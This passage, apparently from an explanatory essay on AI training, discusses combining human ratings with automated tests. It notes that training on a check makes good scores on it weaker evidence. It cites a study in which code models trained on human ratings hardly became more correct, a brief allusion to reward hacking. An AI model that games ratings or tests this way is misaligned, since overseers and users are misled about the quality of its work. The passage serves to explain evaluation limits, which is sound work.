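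Developers can combine human ratings with tests, much as McDonald and colleagues used murmur labels first and then scans. For code, they might reward a program only if it passes the tests, and use human ratings to choose between programs that pass. For a personal essay or advice on a difficult conversation, there may be no test, in which case the raters' blind spots still affect the training.

Once a developer trains on a check, a good score on it is weaker evidence that the model has improved. Wen and colleagues needed benchmark tests that the training hadn't rewarded to see that their programs had hardly become more correct.
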